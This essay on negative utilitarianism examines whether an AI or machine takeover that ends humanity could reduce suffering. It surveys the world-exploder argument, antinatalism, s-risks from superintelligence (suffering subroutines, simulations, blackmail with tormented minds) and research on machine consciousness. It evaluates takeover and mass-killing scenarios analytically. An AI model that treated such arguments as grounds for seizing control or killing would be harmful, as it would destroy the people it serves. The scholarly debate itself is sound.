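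Even so, Benatar need not rank human survival above a takeover that kills. If 500 trillion more people would otherwise be born, the takeover would prevent more than 60,000 births for each of the roughly eight billion people it killed, and he regards each of those births as a serious harm. He writes that earlier extinction may be worse for some people without being worse "all things considered". His objection to carrying out such a takeover is that killing people without proper justification is wrong, even if it results in a better state of affairs.

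Someone who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome cannot make this objection. Roberts notes that if comparing outcomes settles which choices are right, antinatalists must say that extinction is obligatory and survival is wrong. To avoid saying this about extinction by killing, Benatar needs people to have a right not to be killed that holds even when killing them would greatly reduce harm. Most people believe in such a right, but it doesn't follow from the asymmetry.

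If the machines killed everyone without human direction, it might be harder to say who had done wrong. An unfeeling machine may not be a moral agent, in which case the takeover would be more like an asteroid strike, and the blame would fall on whoever built the machines. Benatar would have little objection to a peaceful replacement in which a machine like Thomas Metzinger's imagined benevolent antinatalist superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and then cared for the last people.

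### Two pessimists on how to end

The German pessimists also disagreed about what to do. Schopenhauer wrote of a lifeless Earth but stopped short of recommending childlessness, whereas Philipp Mainländer argued for universal celibacy.

Eduard von Hartmann thought that people should keep developing science and civilization until they discovered how to end all life in the universe. He admitted that people knew far too little to form even a rough picture of how this would happen. His plan requires many more generations of the suffering he wanted to stop, and Benatar would count each one against the plan. Von Hartmann could answer that if humanity died out now, all other life would go on suffering.

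He was also an idealist who believed that the universe would cease to exist if no minds were left to experience it. If he was right, a civilization of non-conscious machines could not outlast the last conscious being, and the first two candidates for a world without suffering, the machine world and the world of stars and rocks, would be impossible.

### Adding autonomy to the theory

In *Exit Duty Generator*, the philosopher Matti Häyry (2023) tries to keep negative utilitarianism while removing its support for killing. He starts from the traditional objection that anyone who must minimize suffering must end all sentient life. His revised theory is based on two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". He argues that, other things being equal, people should reduce the frustration of both. But if reducing it for some people would increase it for others,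 he requires a fuller ethical analysis instead of simply adding up the totals.

Killing someone who wants to live is a conflict of this kind, because it may prevent suffering but overrides her decision about her own life. Häyry says she has a right to live unless something weightier counts against it. Deciding not to have children is different, because a child who never exists has no needs to frustrate. Parents, relatives and governments may be disappointed, but Häyry doesn't think their wishes justify forcing anyone to reproduce. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), he argues that a theory of this kind could justify ending human reproduction and the breeding of factory-farmed animals. He supports human extinction only if it is voluntary.

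In *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, the independent scholar Karim Akerma argues that the revision is unnecessary because suffering has never meant only physical pain. A cow bellows when a farmer takes away her calf, and people suffer when others override their choices. If losing autonomy makes someone suffer, ordinary negative utilitarianism already counts the loss. Akerma thinks a loss that nobody ever notices has no moral importance.

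Akerma applies this reasoning to an imagined case in which he is a castaway who is suffering but has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. He believes that if somebody killed him instantly out of pity and nobody ever found out, no harm would have been done. He also concludes that killing one person in a robbery is worse than ending the whole human race in an instant, because the robbery leaves behind people who suffer from it. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive" and says he would not act on it.

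The castaway case supports Häyry more than Akerma. Most people would say that the killer wronged the castaway by ignoring his wish to live. Häyry's theory agrees, because it counts the need for autonomy separately from the need not to suffer. Without the need for autonomy, the theory would have no objection to the killing. In practice the two philosophers are closer than this suggests. Akerma agrees that if humanity chose to die out, it would have to do so by consensual childlessness, and he opposes forced childlessness because it would cause suffering.

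Because Häyry sends conflicts to a fuller analysis, his theory doesn't conclude from a simple sum that everyone should die, but it also doesn't explain why the wishes of people now alive should prevail over the suffering of everyone who will come later. Like negative preference utilitarianism, it could also rank the successor below an empty universe, if an unfeeling machine can have a will that others can frustrate. Akerma would rank the two equally, since he thinks nothing can frustrate a preference unless somebody is there to notice.

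## Does the ranking imply a duty to destroy the world?

Strict negative utilitarianism not only ranks outcomes but also requires people to choose the one with the least suffering. This seems to make it a duty to kill everyone, provided that the killing itself causes little suffering. That implication is the basis of the world-exploder objection, the most common argument against the theory. The total suffering is the same whether the killer leaves behind an empty universe or a civilization of unfeeling machines.

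### The benevolent world-exploder

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument against his own moral view in 1955. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), Hedenius held a form of consequentialism on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils, much like a lexical threshold view. The argument appeared in *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"), which Petersson (2009) describes as Hedenius's earliest collection of writings on how people should act. Before that, Hedenius had believed that teaching morals was not the job of moral philosophy.

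R. N. Smart, a scholar of religion, published an English version three years later in *Negative Utilitarianism*. In it, a ruler has a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it on any day is certain to reduce suffering, because some of the people alive would otherwise have suffered before dying naturally. This would be true even if nobody were going to have more children. Smart concluded that a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon, and he assumed that the rest of us would call this wicked.

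He made the same point on a smaller scale. If only suffering counts, a painless murder benefits the victim, and his friends should be glad for him. Uncontrolled murder might cause chaos, but the state could prevent that by issuing licences. The murder would not even have to be painless, because most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than they would from being stabbed in the back.

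A ruler who blew up the world would seem to violate Popper's other two principles, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. Smart replied that these principles have a further justification. Tyranny, for example, is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead. Even if the principles needed no further justification, he thought anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously should let it override them.

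Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, repeated the example in his half of *Utilitarianism*, by Smart and Williams (1973). He allowed that someone might find negative utilitarianism attractive enough to accept anyway. Ord writes that a thorough negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with that in everyday life. Even Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who hold a weighted form of negative utilitarianism, have used the argument.

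### What the objection is about

The argument has six steps.

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would leave less suffering.
2. If people go on living, some of them will suffer.
3. Someone can kill everyone painlessly, and every alternative would leave more suffering.
4. So, according to negative utilitarianism, killing everyone is right and doing anything else is wrong.
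5. Killing everyone would be wrong.
6. So negative utilitarianism is false.

The duty depends on the second half of step 3. If the ruler could instead give everyone a life without any suffering, the two options would tie, and killing everyone would be permissible but not obligatory, which most critics would find little better.

Knutsson separates the world-exploder objection from the complaint that negative utilitarianism gives too little weight to happiness. That complaint would apply even if humanity ended peacefully, while the world-exploder objection is about violence. Knutsson thinks it makes the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic.

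Changing the method of extinction can show what someone objects to. Suppose that everyone freely stopped having children and the last people died content. Someone who finds this as bad as the weapon objects mainly to the loss of happiness, while a person who finds it sad, or even acceptable, but is appalled by the weapon objects to killing. The philosopher David Heyd's version of the argument mentions only collective suicide and childlessness, so it isn't about killing other people.

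Two followers of Popper, H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins, defended him in 1963. Acton argued that J. J. C. Smart had confused reducing suffering with eliminating it, and that Popper wanted only to reduce it. Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, recounts Smart's retort that this is like denying that zero is a number. On Acton's behalf, Tabatabaei suggests comparing Popper's aim to that of an overweight person who wants to lose some weight but not all of it. Acton's reply still fails for the strict theory, because a dieter has a healthy weight to aim for, while a strict negative utilitarian's ideal amount of suffering is none.

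### Killing and replacing

Many critics of negative utilitarianism are classical utilitarians. Others are prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Knutsson replies that their theories would also justify killing everyone, though in different circumstances, so the objection gives them no reason to prefer those theories.

He collects five cases from earlier writers. The table gives each case invented figures for future happiness and suffering and shows what each theory implies if there are only two options.

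| Case | If everyone lives | If someone kills everyone | Negative utilitarianism | Classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 1,000 happiness, 100 suffering | 0 and 0 | Kill | Spare |
| Paradise with Suffering | 1,000,000 happiness, 1 suffering | 0 and 0 | Kill | Spare |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | 1,000 happiness, 1,100 suffering | 0 and 0 | Kill | Kill |
| Suboptimal Earth | 1,000 happiness, 100 suffering | New beings with 1,101 happiness, 200 suffering | Spare | Kill |
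| Suboptimal Paradise | 1,000,000 happiness, 0 suffering | New beings with 1,000,001 happiness, 0 suffering | Either | Kill |

Elimination is R. N. Smart's case, and Paradise with Suffering is the pinprick case with killing added. In Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, the future contains more suffering than happiness. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could become a world-exploder only by believing, like Schopenhauer, that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that nothing close to this pessimism is necessary, since everyone now alive could be happy as long as the future as a whole would go badly.

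Suboptimal Earth doesn't require pessimism. The killer replaces everyone with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, who have slightly more well-being in total. In the table, the newcomers suffer twice as much as humans would have, but their extra happiness raises the total from 900 to 901, so a classical utilitarian must approve. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims have wonderful lives without any suffering, and their replacements are slightly happier overall. Negative utilitarianism permits this killing but doesn't require it, because nobody suffers in either outcome.

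Followers of each theory would therefore approve of some machine takeovers. A classical utilitarian who expects a good human future would accept sentient machines that were slightly happier than people, though not the non-conscious successor. A strict negative utilitarian would accept the non-conscious successor but reject sentient machines that suffered more than people would have.

Dale Jamieson described the argument about replacement in 1984. Knutsson notes that academic philosophers have barely mentioned it since, although they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart also treated the two theories differently. In his half of the book with Williams, he asks whether replacing most human beings with a larger population of contented sheep and pigs would increase happiness. He sets the question aside because it could never arise in practice, but he could have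 said the same about a ruler with a perfectly painless weapon.

Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, has welcomed the idea of other beings replacing humanity. In a 2016 Swedish newspaper article, translated by Knutsson, he writes that it is good for the old to make way for new generations who see the world with fresh eyes, and he asks why "we" wouldn't step down for beings who were wiser, more peaceful and far happier. He expects genetically improved beings to come first and artificial intelligences later, until, in the night sky, "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". For a classical utilitarian, whether such a replacement is good depends on the successors' happiness.

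As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing anyone to make room for the robots, and he may be thinking of a peaceful and gradual change. But if total well-being is all that matters, a violent replacement is worse than a peaceful one only because of its effects on well-being. With enough robots, those effects would be too small to matter. Tännsjö appears to endorse R. N. Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism.

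A negative utilitarian can answer Tännsjö by pointing to the torture that future people may suffer. Knutsson cites Edward Peters, who wrote in a book on torture that late twentieth-century methods cause far more intense pain than earlier ones. Future methods could easily be worse, and Knutsson asks why humanity shouldn't step down to spare the victims.

Knutsson finds the classical utilitarian's killings more objectionable than the negative utilitarian's. Killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Extra happiness for new beings doesn't seem enough to justify killing.

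These examples are imperfect analogies for the ruler. The vet spares the animal its own pain, and the officer shoots an attacker. The ruler kills innocent people who want to live, and most of the suffering he prevents would have been other people's. He is more like the sheriff who frames and executes an innocent man to prevent riots, a case that is a standard objection to every kind of utilitarianism. Killing to prevent agony may still be easier to understand than killing for a little more joy, but most people would condemn both.

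Ajantaival (2022), a defence of suffering-focused views, gives further examples. If happiness and suffering in a world were exactly balanced, classical utilitarians would have to prefer that everyone died painlessly before one more pinprick brought the total below zero. They would also have to give up an everlasting world of contented people who feel no positive pleasure for a world of intense bliss that ended in hellish suffering, as long as there was enough bliss. Knutsson thinks the problem extends to some theories that value things besides well-being. If beauty also had value and courage were a virtue, a brave person might still have to replace everyone with happier beings in a more beautiful world.

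These comparisons work only against rivals who also think that people should bring about the best outcome. As Tabatabaei observes, the reply may answer utilitarian critics, but it does not defend negative utilitarianism. Someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong in all five cases can reject both theories.

### Rights that limit what anyone may do

Benatar needs a right not to be killed, which is a side-constraint, a limit on what people may do even to bring about a better outcome. Anyone who accepts such a right can keep the negative utilitarian ranking and still hold that the ruler must not use his weapon.

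Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, describes philosophers who see the totalitarian potential of negative utilitarianism and add human rights as a side-constraint. It compares this constrained view to a political party within a democracy. In his reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding writes that philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld give suffering special importance but also hold other values that would prohibit attempts to destroy the world.

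In *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, Ajantaival (2023) lists several moral theories that someone could combine with such a ranking. In virtue ethics, people should develop a good character, and a kind and honest person would not secretly murder people to spare them pain. In social contract theories, people should follow the rules they would agree to live by, and few would agree to a rule that allowed others to kill them for their own good. In care ethics, people should respond to others on their own terms, which includes considering the goals that others think are worth some suffering. Views of this kind have plenty of support, since only 21% of the 1,741 English-speaking philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured consequentialism alone.

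R. N. Smart's replies to Popper are less effective here. Smart thought that the duty to reduce suffering should override any principle that conflicted with it, but people who accept a side-constraint deny that. He also suggested that resistance to tyranny is only a means of preventing misery. This seems to fit Popper, who, as Vinding notes, described such resistance as an attempt to safeguard his other two principles. But a right not to be killed doesn't have to depend on the misery that killing causes.

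Ajantaival also suggests that a consequentialist could count acts such as murder as bad in themselves, and so among the things to minimize. This would protect people much less than a right does. If half a million people would otherwise be murdered every year, the total after 16,000 years would equal the number of murders the ruler would commit by killing all eight billion people now alive. If humanity would last longer than that, using the weapon would minimize the number of murders. A side-constraint avoids this result because it forbids the ruler to kill, even if doing so would prevent more killings later.

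J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following rules regardless of the consequences. He thought people who do this can look heartless, because they seem to care more about an abstract rule than about human misery. The charge is fair when keeping a rule helps nobody, but much less convincing when the people the rule protects are about to die. Still, a defender of rights should admit that if the ruler holds back, some people he could have spared will suffer terribly.

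A right not to be killed also does little to rule out letting others die. Suppose non-conscious machines are about to kill everyone painlessly, and one woman could switch them off. If she thinks the world they would leave behind is better than human survival, and the only side-constraint she accepts is against killing, she has a reason to leave them running. Condemning this requires a duty to rescue people as well. Virtue ethics could provide one, since, as Ajantaival observes, a virtuous person would not walk past a drowning child.

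### Better results without calculation

Indirect utilitarianism, associated above all with R. M. Hare, holds that the right act is the one with the best results but that people should rarely try to work out which act that is. People make mistakes when they calculate, and they usually do more good by internalizing moral rules and developing a decent character. A negative utilitarian could likewise argue that she should become a person who would never kill everyone.

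Knutsson does not think this answers the objection. The standard of rightness stays the same, so killing everyone could still be right even if a person with the best possible character would refuse to do it. The best character might also differ between people, with almost everyone incapable of mass killing but at least one president, dictator or corporate leader prepared to do it when enough was at stake. And if people should ever calculate the consequences before acting, a choice about the whole future seems an obvious time to do so.

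Ajantaival defends a similar approach, which he calls multi-level consequentialism. He recommends calculation only in rare situations, such as high-stakes choices where the usual rules conflict or might lead to very bad results. In practice, he expects established norms against violence to easily outweigh any case for breaking them. But R. N. Smart's ruler seems to face one of those rare situations.

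An indirect utilitarian might add that people can sense what others are prepared to do, so someone open to killing everyone would make them uneasy and would find it harder to do good. Knutsson points out that classical and negative utilitarians can both use this argument, so it doesn't favour either theory. It helps to explain why a sincere negative utilitarian might pose no danger to the people around her, but she would still have to say that a ruler who used the weapon had done the right thing.

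Rule consequentialists go further and change the standard of rightness, holding that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally applied them. Ajantaival thinks that rules permitting unprovoked murder would lead to more conflict and hostility, and so to more suffering. Clark Wolf, whom Tabatabaei quotes, similarly argues that if a government quietly and painlessly killed its most miserable citizens, people would find out and live in fear.

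J. J. C. Smart thought that rule consequentialists were also guilty of rule worship. If a rule is meant to produce good results, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would produce better ones. He also drew on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that a rule should include any exception that would do good. The rule against murder would then have an exception for using weapons that kill everyone instantly and painlessly.

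A rule consequentialist can reply that people would live in terror of this exception before anyone used it. This seems right, but it may not persuade a negative utilitarian. If humanity would otherwise last for millions of years, a few decades of terror would cause less suffering than the weapon would prevent.

### Cooperation and nonviolence

Ajantaival argues that negative utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who want the world to continue, especially since almost everyone wants to prevent the worst kinds of suffering. He recommends "pragmatically absolute" nonviolence, meaning that people should allow no exceptions because this leads to better results. He thinks a breakdown of respect for others would make suffering on an enormous scale more likely. Knutsson adds that a negative utilitarian has reason to make other people happier when this takes little effort,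 simply because those people care about happiness.

Suppose human survival would involve 100 units of suffering. A group that tried to end humanity by force would have a one-in-ten chance of success, and failure would leave a more violent world with 150 units. The attempt would lead to 135 units on average. If the same group worked with other people on pain relief and mental health, it might reduce the total to 60. Cooperation would be much better by the group's own standard, and everyone else would prefer it too.

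This argument applies to nearly any real situation, but not to Smart's example, where the ruler is certain to succeed and will never need anyone's help again. People might also worry about making an agreement with someone who would keep it only while it reduced suffering. They would have more reason to trust her if she thought they were entitled to a say in whether they lived or died, but then she would be accepting that people have rights.

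### The reversal test

Ajantaival also questions the intuition that it would be terrible to end an imperfect world. People tend to prefer things as they are, and they judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. He gives the example of Bob, who opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If Bob would also not want to take it away from patients who already had it, he is probably just attached to the way things are.

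To apply this test to the end of the world, Ajantaival assumes that only outcomes matter. On that assumption, allowing a world to continue has the same result as creating it from nothing at that moment. He therefore asks whether someone outside an imperfect world should create it, rather than whether someone should end it. His example is a world with any number of blissful lives, each completely cut off from the others, in which one person has a very minor problem. On the views he defends, it is better not to create this world, because that person would be troubled and nobody would miss the world if it didn't exist.

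This may be a good test for status quo bias, but many people will pass it and still disagree with Ajantaival. The survey participants who judged when a mixed population was better than nothing were answering much the same question. Most of them would presumably be glad to create a world in which almost everyone was blissful and one person had a minor problem.

The test also leaves out the killing. The ruler kills people who have plans and want to carry them out, whereas not creating a world kills nobody. Someone can refuse to create an imperfect world and also refuse to destroy one, as Benatar does, without being biased towards the status quo. Ajantaival would disagree, but only because he assumes that a choice is only as good or bad as its effects on people's experiences. Critics who object to the killing itself reject that assumption.

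He suggests that our opposition to violence may mislead us in examples like this. In real life, killing causes terror and grief, and it may be hard to set these aside when a philosopher tells us to imagine they are absent. That is possible, but people also object to killings that cause no distress, such as that of Chao's hermit, and they can give the victim's wish to live as their reason.

### From reducing suffering to ending life

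Tabatabaei worries more about what happens to people who think only about reducing suffering than about imaginary rulers. He complains that defenders of negative utilitarianism rely too much on practical obstacles. David Pearce, for example, argues that nobody could plan the extinction of all life without causing great distress, so a negative utilitarian need not support it. Tabatabaei thinks such replies leave out the danger that people will gradually go from reducing suffering to eliminating those who suffer.

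He supports this with very different examples. Some people kill themselves to escape unbearable pain, and some parents kill their children because they believe they are protecting them from a terrible future. Many more people get rid of a smaller source of distress by ending a friendship, moving abroad or giving up sugar. Tabatabaei's main examples are religious movements that went from small renunciations to mass death. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana whose leader, Jim Jones, had promised a socialist paradise. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, cut themselves off from society, and some had themselves castrated to escape sexual desire. The group died in a mass suicide in 1997.

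These examples show that people sometimes end lives to end suffering, but they provide little evidence about negative utilitarianism. The members of Heaven's Gate believed that their souls would board a spacecraft and receive new bodies, so they were not trying to end experience. At Jonestown, people who refused to drink the poison were injected with it. Both groups seem to show the danger of isolation and obedience to one leader, which can arise as easily in movements that promise happiness as in those that promise relief from suffering.

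A danger of this kind, if real, would be a good reason to teach negative utilitarianism alongside firm limits on what people may do in its name, but it would not show that the theory is false. Tabatabaei recommends a fundamental right to life, a wider range of values, or a recognition that suffering can help people grow. He is not sure that the right to life would be a reliable barrier, given utilitarianism's secular foundations. His worry would be justified if the right were only a means of reducing suffering. A side-constraint would be more secure because it would apply regardless of its results.

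### The painless case

R. N. Smart designed his example to exclude the practical objections, so a strict negative utilitarian who judges each act by its results must say that the ruler should use the weapon. She can deny that such a case will ever arise, or that it should affect how anyone lives, but she can't say that using the weapon would be wrong.

She could instead argue that people's horror at the example is unreliable. Tännsjö uses this argument to defend classical utilitarianism against the case of a doctor who can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs. He thinks the doctor should do it if there are no bad side effects. In his view, people recoil because evolution has made them reluctant to kill at close quarters with physical force, and whether a killing is done that way has no moral importance. But Smart's ruler kills from a distance, and people recoil from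 that too.

In an appendix that he cut from the published paper, Knutsson says a negative utilitarian could reply that perhaps critics fail to imagine how much suffering the future would contain. He adds that one can avoid this issue by using smaller numbers and ordinary levels of suffering. Imagine an island of a hundred people, unknown to the rest of the world, who have the usual illnesses and disappointments and are glad to be alive. Their suffering is easy to imagine. If someone could kill them all in their sleep, and no other option would leave as little suffering, strict negative utilitarianism would make killing them a duty.

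## Would replacement by machines reduce suffering in fact?

R. N. Smart's ruler knows exactly what his weapon will do, but nobody who builds a powerful AI knows its effects that precisely. So far the successor civilization has contained no suffering by definition, but after a real takeover it might contain some. Anyone who ranks real futures by their suffering therefore has to estimate how much the machines' world would contain and how much there would be if humanity survived.

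### Where the suffering could come from

People might be wrong to believe that the machines are not conscious. Suppose engineers train their systems to deny having feelings, and the systems later replace humanity. The denials would not be evidence that the systems lack feelings, and if some of the machines did suffer, no human would be left to find out.

A civilization could also be led by machines that have no experience while the systems under them have a great deal. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build to carry out its plans. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and since evolution arrived at it, it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed worker robots might give them pain if that was the most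 efficient way to guide them and its goals didn't include their welfare. Sotala and Gloor use Brian Tomasik's term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that suffer in this way.

These workers might suffer without feeling any pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones such as joy encourage play, which gradually builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might give them negative emotions but not joy, because they would not need what play builds.

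All this is conjecture, because it assumes that pain itself, rather than just a signal of damage, would be the best way to protect a robot from harm. Pain does protect animals, but that doesn't show that an engineer starting from scratch would choose it.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. A superintelligence might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them afterwards. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilizations are, which could repeat hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering. If it came into conflict with someone who cared about suffering, it could blackmail them by creating minds in torment.

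The machines might leave the forests and oceans alone. Wild animals would then go on starving and being eaten, whether or not the machines felt anything.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Machines could spread beyond Earth, so a mistake about their feelings could affect an enormous number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around just one star lived in agony, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

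Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than Earth has seen so far. They describe three types of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, perhaps only a small fraction of the population suffers terribly at some point in time, but the population is so large that this suffering exceeds everything in Earth's history many times over.
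- In a *net suffering outcome*, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two if there were enough happiness elsewhere or later, but would never accept the third. For a strict negative utilitarian, a galaxy in which 99% of people are blissful and 1% are in agony could be far worse than a single planet on which everyone is miserable.

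A superintelligence could cause vast suffering through indifference, by creating workers or simulations that suffer, or by getting human values almost right. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might preserve the pain of childbirth for the sake of propriety on every planet it settled. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to do this. Sotala and Gloor therefore think that a small error in giving an AI human values could lead to much more suffering than giving it goals completely unlike ours.

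But a superintelligence with humane values and control over the whole world could also prevent suffering that nobody else could. Bostrom has pointed out that anxious or unhappy digital workers might turn out to be more productive than happy ones, in which case competition could drive companies that refused to use them out of business. Technology could also allow a tyrant to keep prisoners alive and in torment indefinitely, or game designers to fill their worlds with characters who can feel pain.

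History provides the best evidence that progress can multiply suffering. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and industrial farming contributed to the slaughter of 68 billion animals in 2012. Sotala and Gloor, however, cite Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap, so cheaper meat grown from cells could end the practice, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. The historical record shows that technology can greatly increase or reduce suffering, but it contains no case of a machine that suffered.

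Even people who prioritize s-risks don't think the worst ones are likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, these seem much less likely than human extinction.

### The break-even probability

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014) leaves open whether an AI under human control or an uncontrolled one would create more suffering. But Knutsson reports that Tomasik has also argued that human extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds of extinction. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody from Earth would be left to settle other planets, whereas an AI that killed everyone would remain. It might spread through space to gather resources for whatever goals it had, and create sentient beings as it went.

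Tomasik thinks advanced AI is the only known technology that is highly likely to cause complete human extinction, and that extinction by AI is also the kind most likely to leave far more sentient beings behind. Knutsson infers that trying to kill everyone with AI would probably not be the right act even under negative utilitarianism.

The running example shows how small the chance of suffering machines needs to be. Human survival contains 100 units of suffering. Suppose that the successor contains none if its machines feel nothing, but 10,000 units if they suffer. If the probability that they suffer is *p*, the expected suffering in the successor world is

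10,000 × *p*

This equals 100 when *p* is 1%. At any higher probability, strict negative utilitarianism ranks human survival above the takeover. At 5%, for example, the successor's expected suffering is 500 units. If the takeover itself caused 20 units, the break-even probability would fall to 0.8%.

The figure of 10,000 is only a hundred times the human total, and a civilization that spread across galaxies could exceed it many times over. With a million units of suffering, the break-even probability is 0.01%. With a hundred billion, it is one in a billion, and the comparison depends on a number that nobody can estimate. Many people distrust arguments that rely on such tiny chances, and Sotala and Gloor say that a risk merits work only if it has a reasonable probability. So it matters greatly whether the chance that machines will suffer is tiny or substantial.

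A lexical threshold view can give two different answers, depending on how it handles risk. Suppose that human survival is certain to include a thousand tortured lives, while the machine world has a 5% chance of including a million. Minimizing the chance that anybody lives such a life favors the machines, but minimizing the expected number of such lives favors human survival, because a thousand is less than 50,000. The second approach seems better, since the first treats a million victims as no worse than one.

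### Could machines feel anything?

Researchers disagree widely about whether machines can be conscious. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, concludes that attempts so far have most likely not produced a machine that is conscious in the human sense, though some views about the nature of reality allow that artificial agents might already have some form of experience. She distinguishes *functional* consciousness, the computation that underlies conscious thought, from *phenomenal* consciousness, what an experience feels like. Researchers can look for functional consciousness in a machine, but the machine can suffer only if it has phenomenal consciousness, and nobody knows how to infer one from the other.

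More recent work has not settled whether AI systems are conscious, according to Hoel (2026) in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. One approach applies many theories of consciousness to an AI system and combines the results into a single probability that it is conscious. Hoel reports that in the latest attempt, by Shamil Chandaria and colleagues, this probability ranges from 1% to 80% depending on the assumptions.

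In the running example, that range spans the break-even point. If conscious machines would have an even chance of suffering 10,000 units, then a 1% chance of consciousness gives an expected suffering of 50 units, and the successor ranks above human survival. An 80% chance gives 4,000 units, and the successor ranks far below. A future civilization might also run on machines very different from those researchers study now.

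Experiments have been hard to interpret too. In September 2026, Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg reported a "pain axis" in language models, an internal representation of harm to the model, which the model supposedly acted to relieve. Eleven days later they revised the paper, changing its title and interpretation. James Allchin and two colleagues tried to replicate the result, and Hoel says there were serious doubts about whether the pain axis drove the behaviour. He adds that an earlier claim that models can introspect was also confounded.

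Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude contains a global workspace. On one leading theory, information becomes conscious when a system like this makes it available to many parts of the mind at once. Hoel describes a dispute over whether the researchers had interpreted the theory too loosely in order to apply it to Claude. Asking models whether they are conscious doesn't help much either. In one study, models from three families did not believe they were conscious and showed no sign of lying about it, but Hoel thinks an AI's beliefs about its own consciousness depend heavily on its training.

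This evidence shows how poor the current methods are. It doesn't establish that language models suffer or that they can't. Anyone who put the probability of machine suffering at one in a million would be claiming to know much more than researchers in the field do.

80,000 Hours reports that Mogensen suspects there may be no fact about whether a given AI is conscious. The answer might depend on how people use the word "conscious". If so, further research will not find the right number between 1% and 80%, and there may be no fact about whether a particular machine future contains less suffering than human survival.

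### Machines designed to feel nothing

In November 2026, Hoel proposed that we stop trying to find out whether AI is conscious and instead build systems that almost certainly aren't. He calls such systems "qualiaphobic", after *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. They would be designed so that theories of consciousness apply to them as little as possible.

He starts from a lookup table, a device that stores an answer for every possible input and simply reads it out. A table large enough to hold an intelligent conversation would be astronomically big, but it would do nothing between receiving a question and returning the stored reply. Hoel's argument that it has minimal potential for consciousness goes as follows:

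1. A theory of consciousness makes its predictions from what happens inside a system, from the system's behaviour, or from both.
2. Almost nothing happens inside a lookup table, so any theory that requires internal activity rules it out.
3. Only theories based purely on behaviour could count the table as conscious.
4. These theories are badly flawed. Scientists judge whether a system is conscious by its behaviour, so a theory that uses the same behaviour to make its predictions can't fail the test. Such theories also struggle with people who are dreaming or completely paralysed, who have experiences but show little or no sign of them.

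Engineers could then make real networks more like lookup tables by training a shallower network to imitate a deep one, or by replacing some of the deep network's calculations with stored results. Hoel also suggests designs that could not bind separate pieces of information into a unified experience, and designs that lack whatever consciousness requires under the most popular theories. Anthropic's researchers have already disabled much of the workspace they found in Claude. The model kept most of its language ability but got worse at multi-step reasoning.

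The title of Hoel's opening section refers to a "provably non-conscious AI world", but his methods don't prove that an AI is non-conscious. He acknowledges that consciousness might survive in possibilities the design fails to exclude, and that engineers might then become overconfident. Disabling one mechanism may not be enough, because networks of this kind can partly repair themselves. Replacing parts of a network with separate tables also differs from turning the whole network into one table. Nobody yet knows how much the stronger methods would cost or whether they would work on the most advanced models.

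These methods also need an original system to produce the answers, and that system may suffer before the copy exists. A table can only store answers that have already been worked out, and a shallow network needs a deep one to imitate. The methods would still help if people ran the original briefly and the copy for centuries.

Even partial success could change the ranking. If better designs reduced the chance of machine suffering from 10% to 0.5%, the successor's expected suffering would drop from 1,000 units to 50, below the 100 units for human survival. But the machines would have to keep those designs, and a civilization that could redesign itself might bring back whatever its builders had removed if that made it more capable. On views that count frustrated desires even when nobody feels them, guaranteeing that the machines were non-conscious would still not ensure a score of zero.

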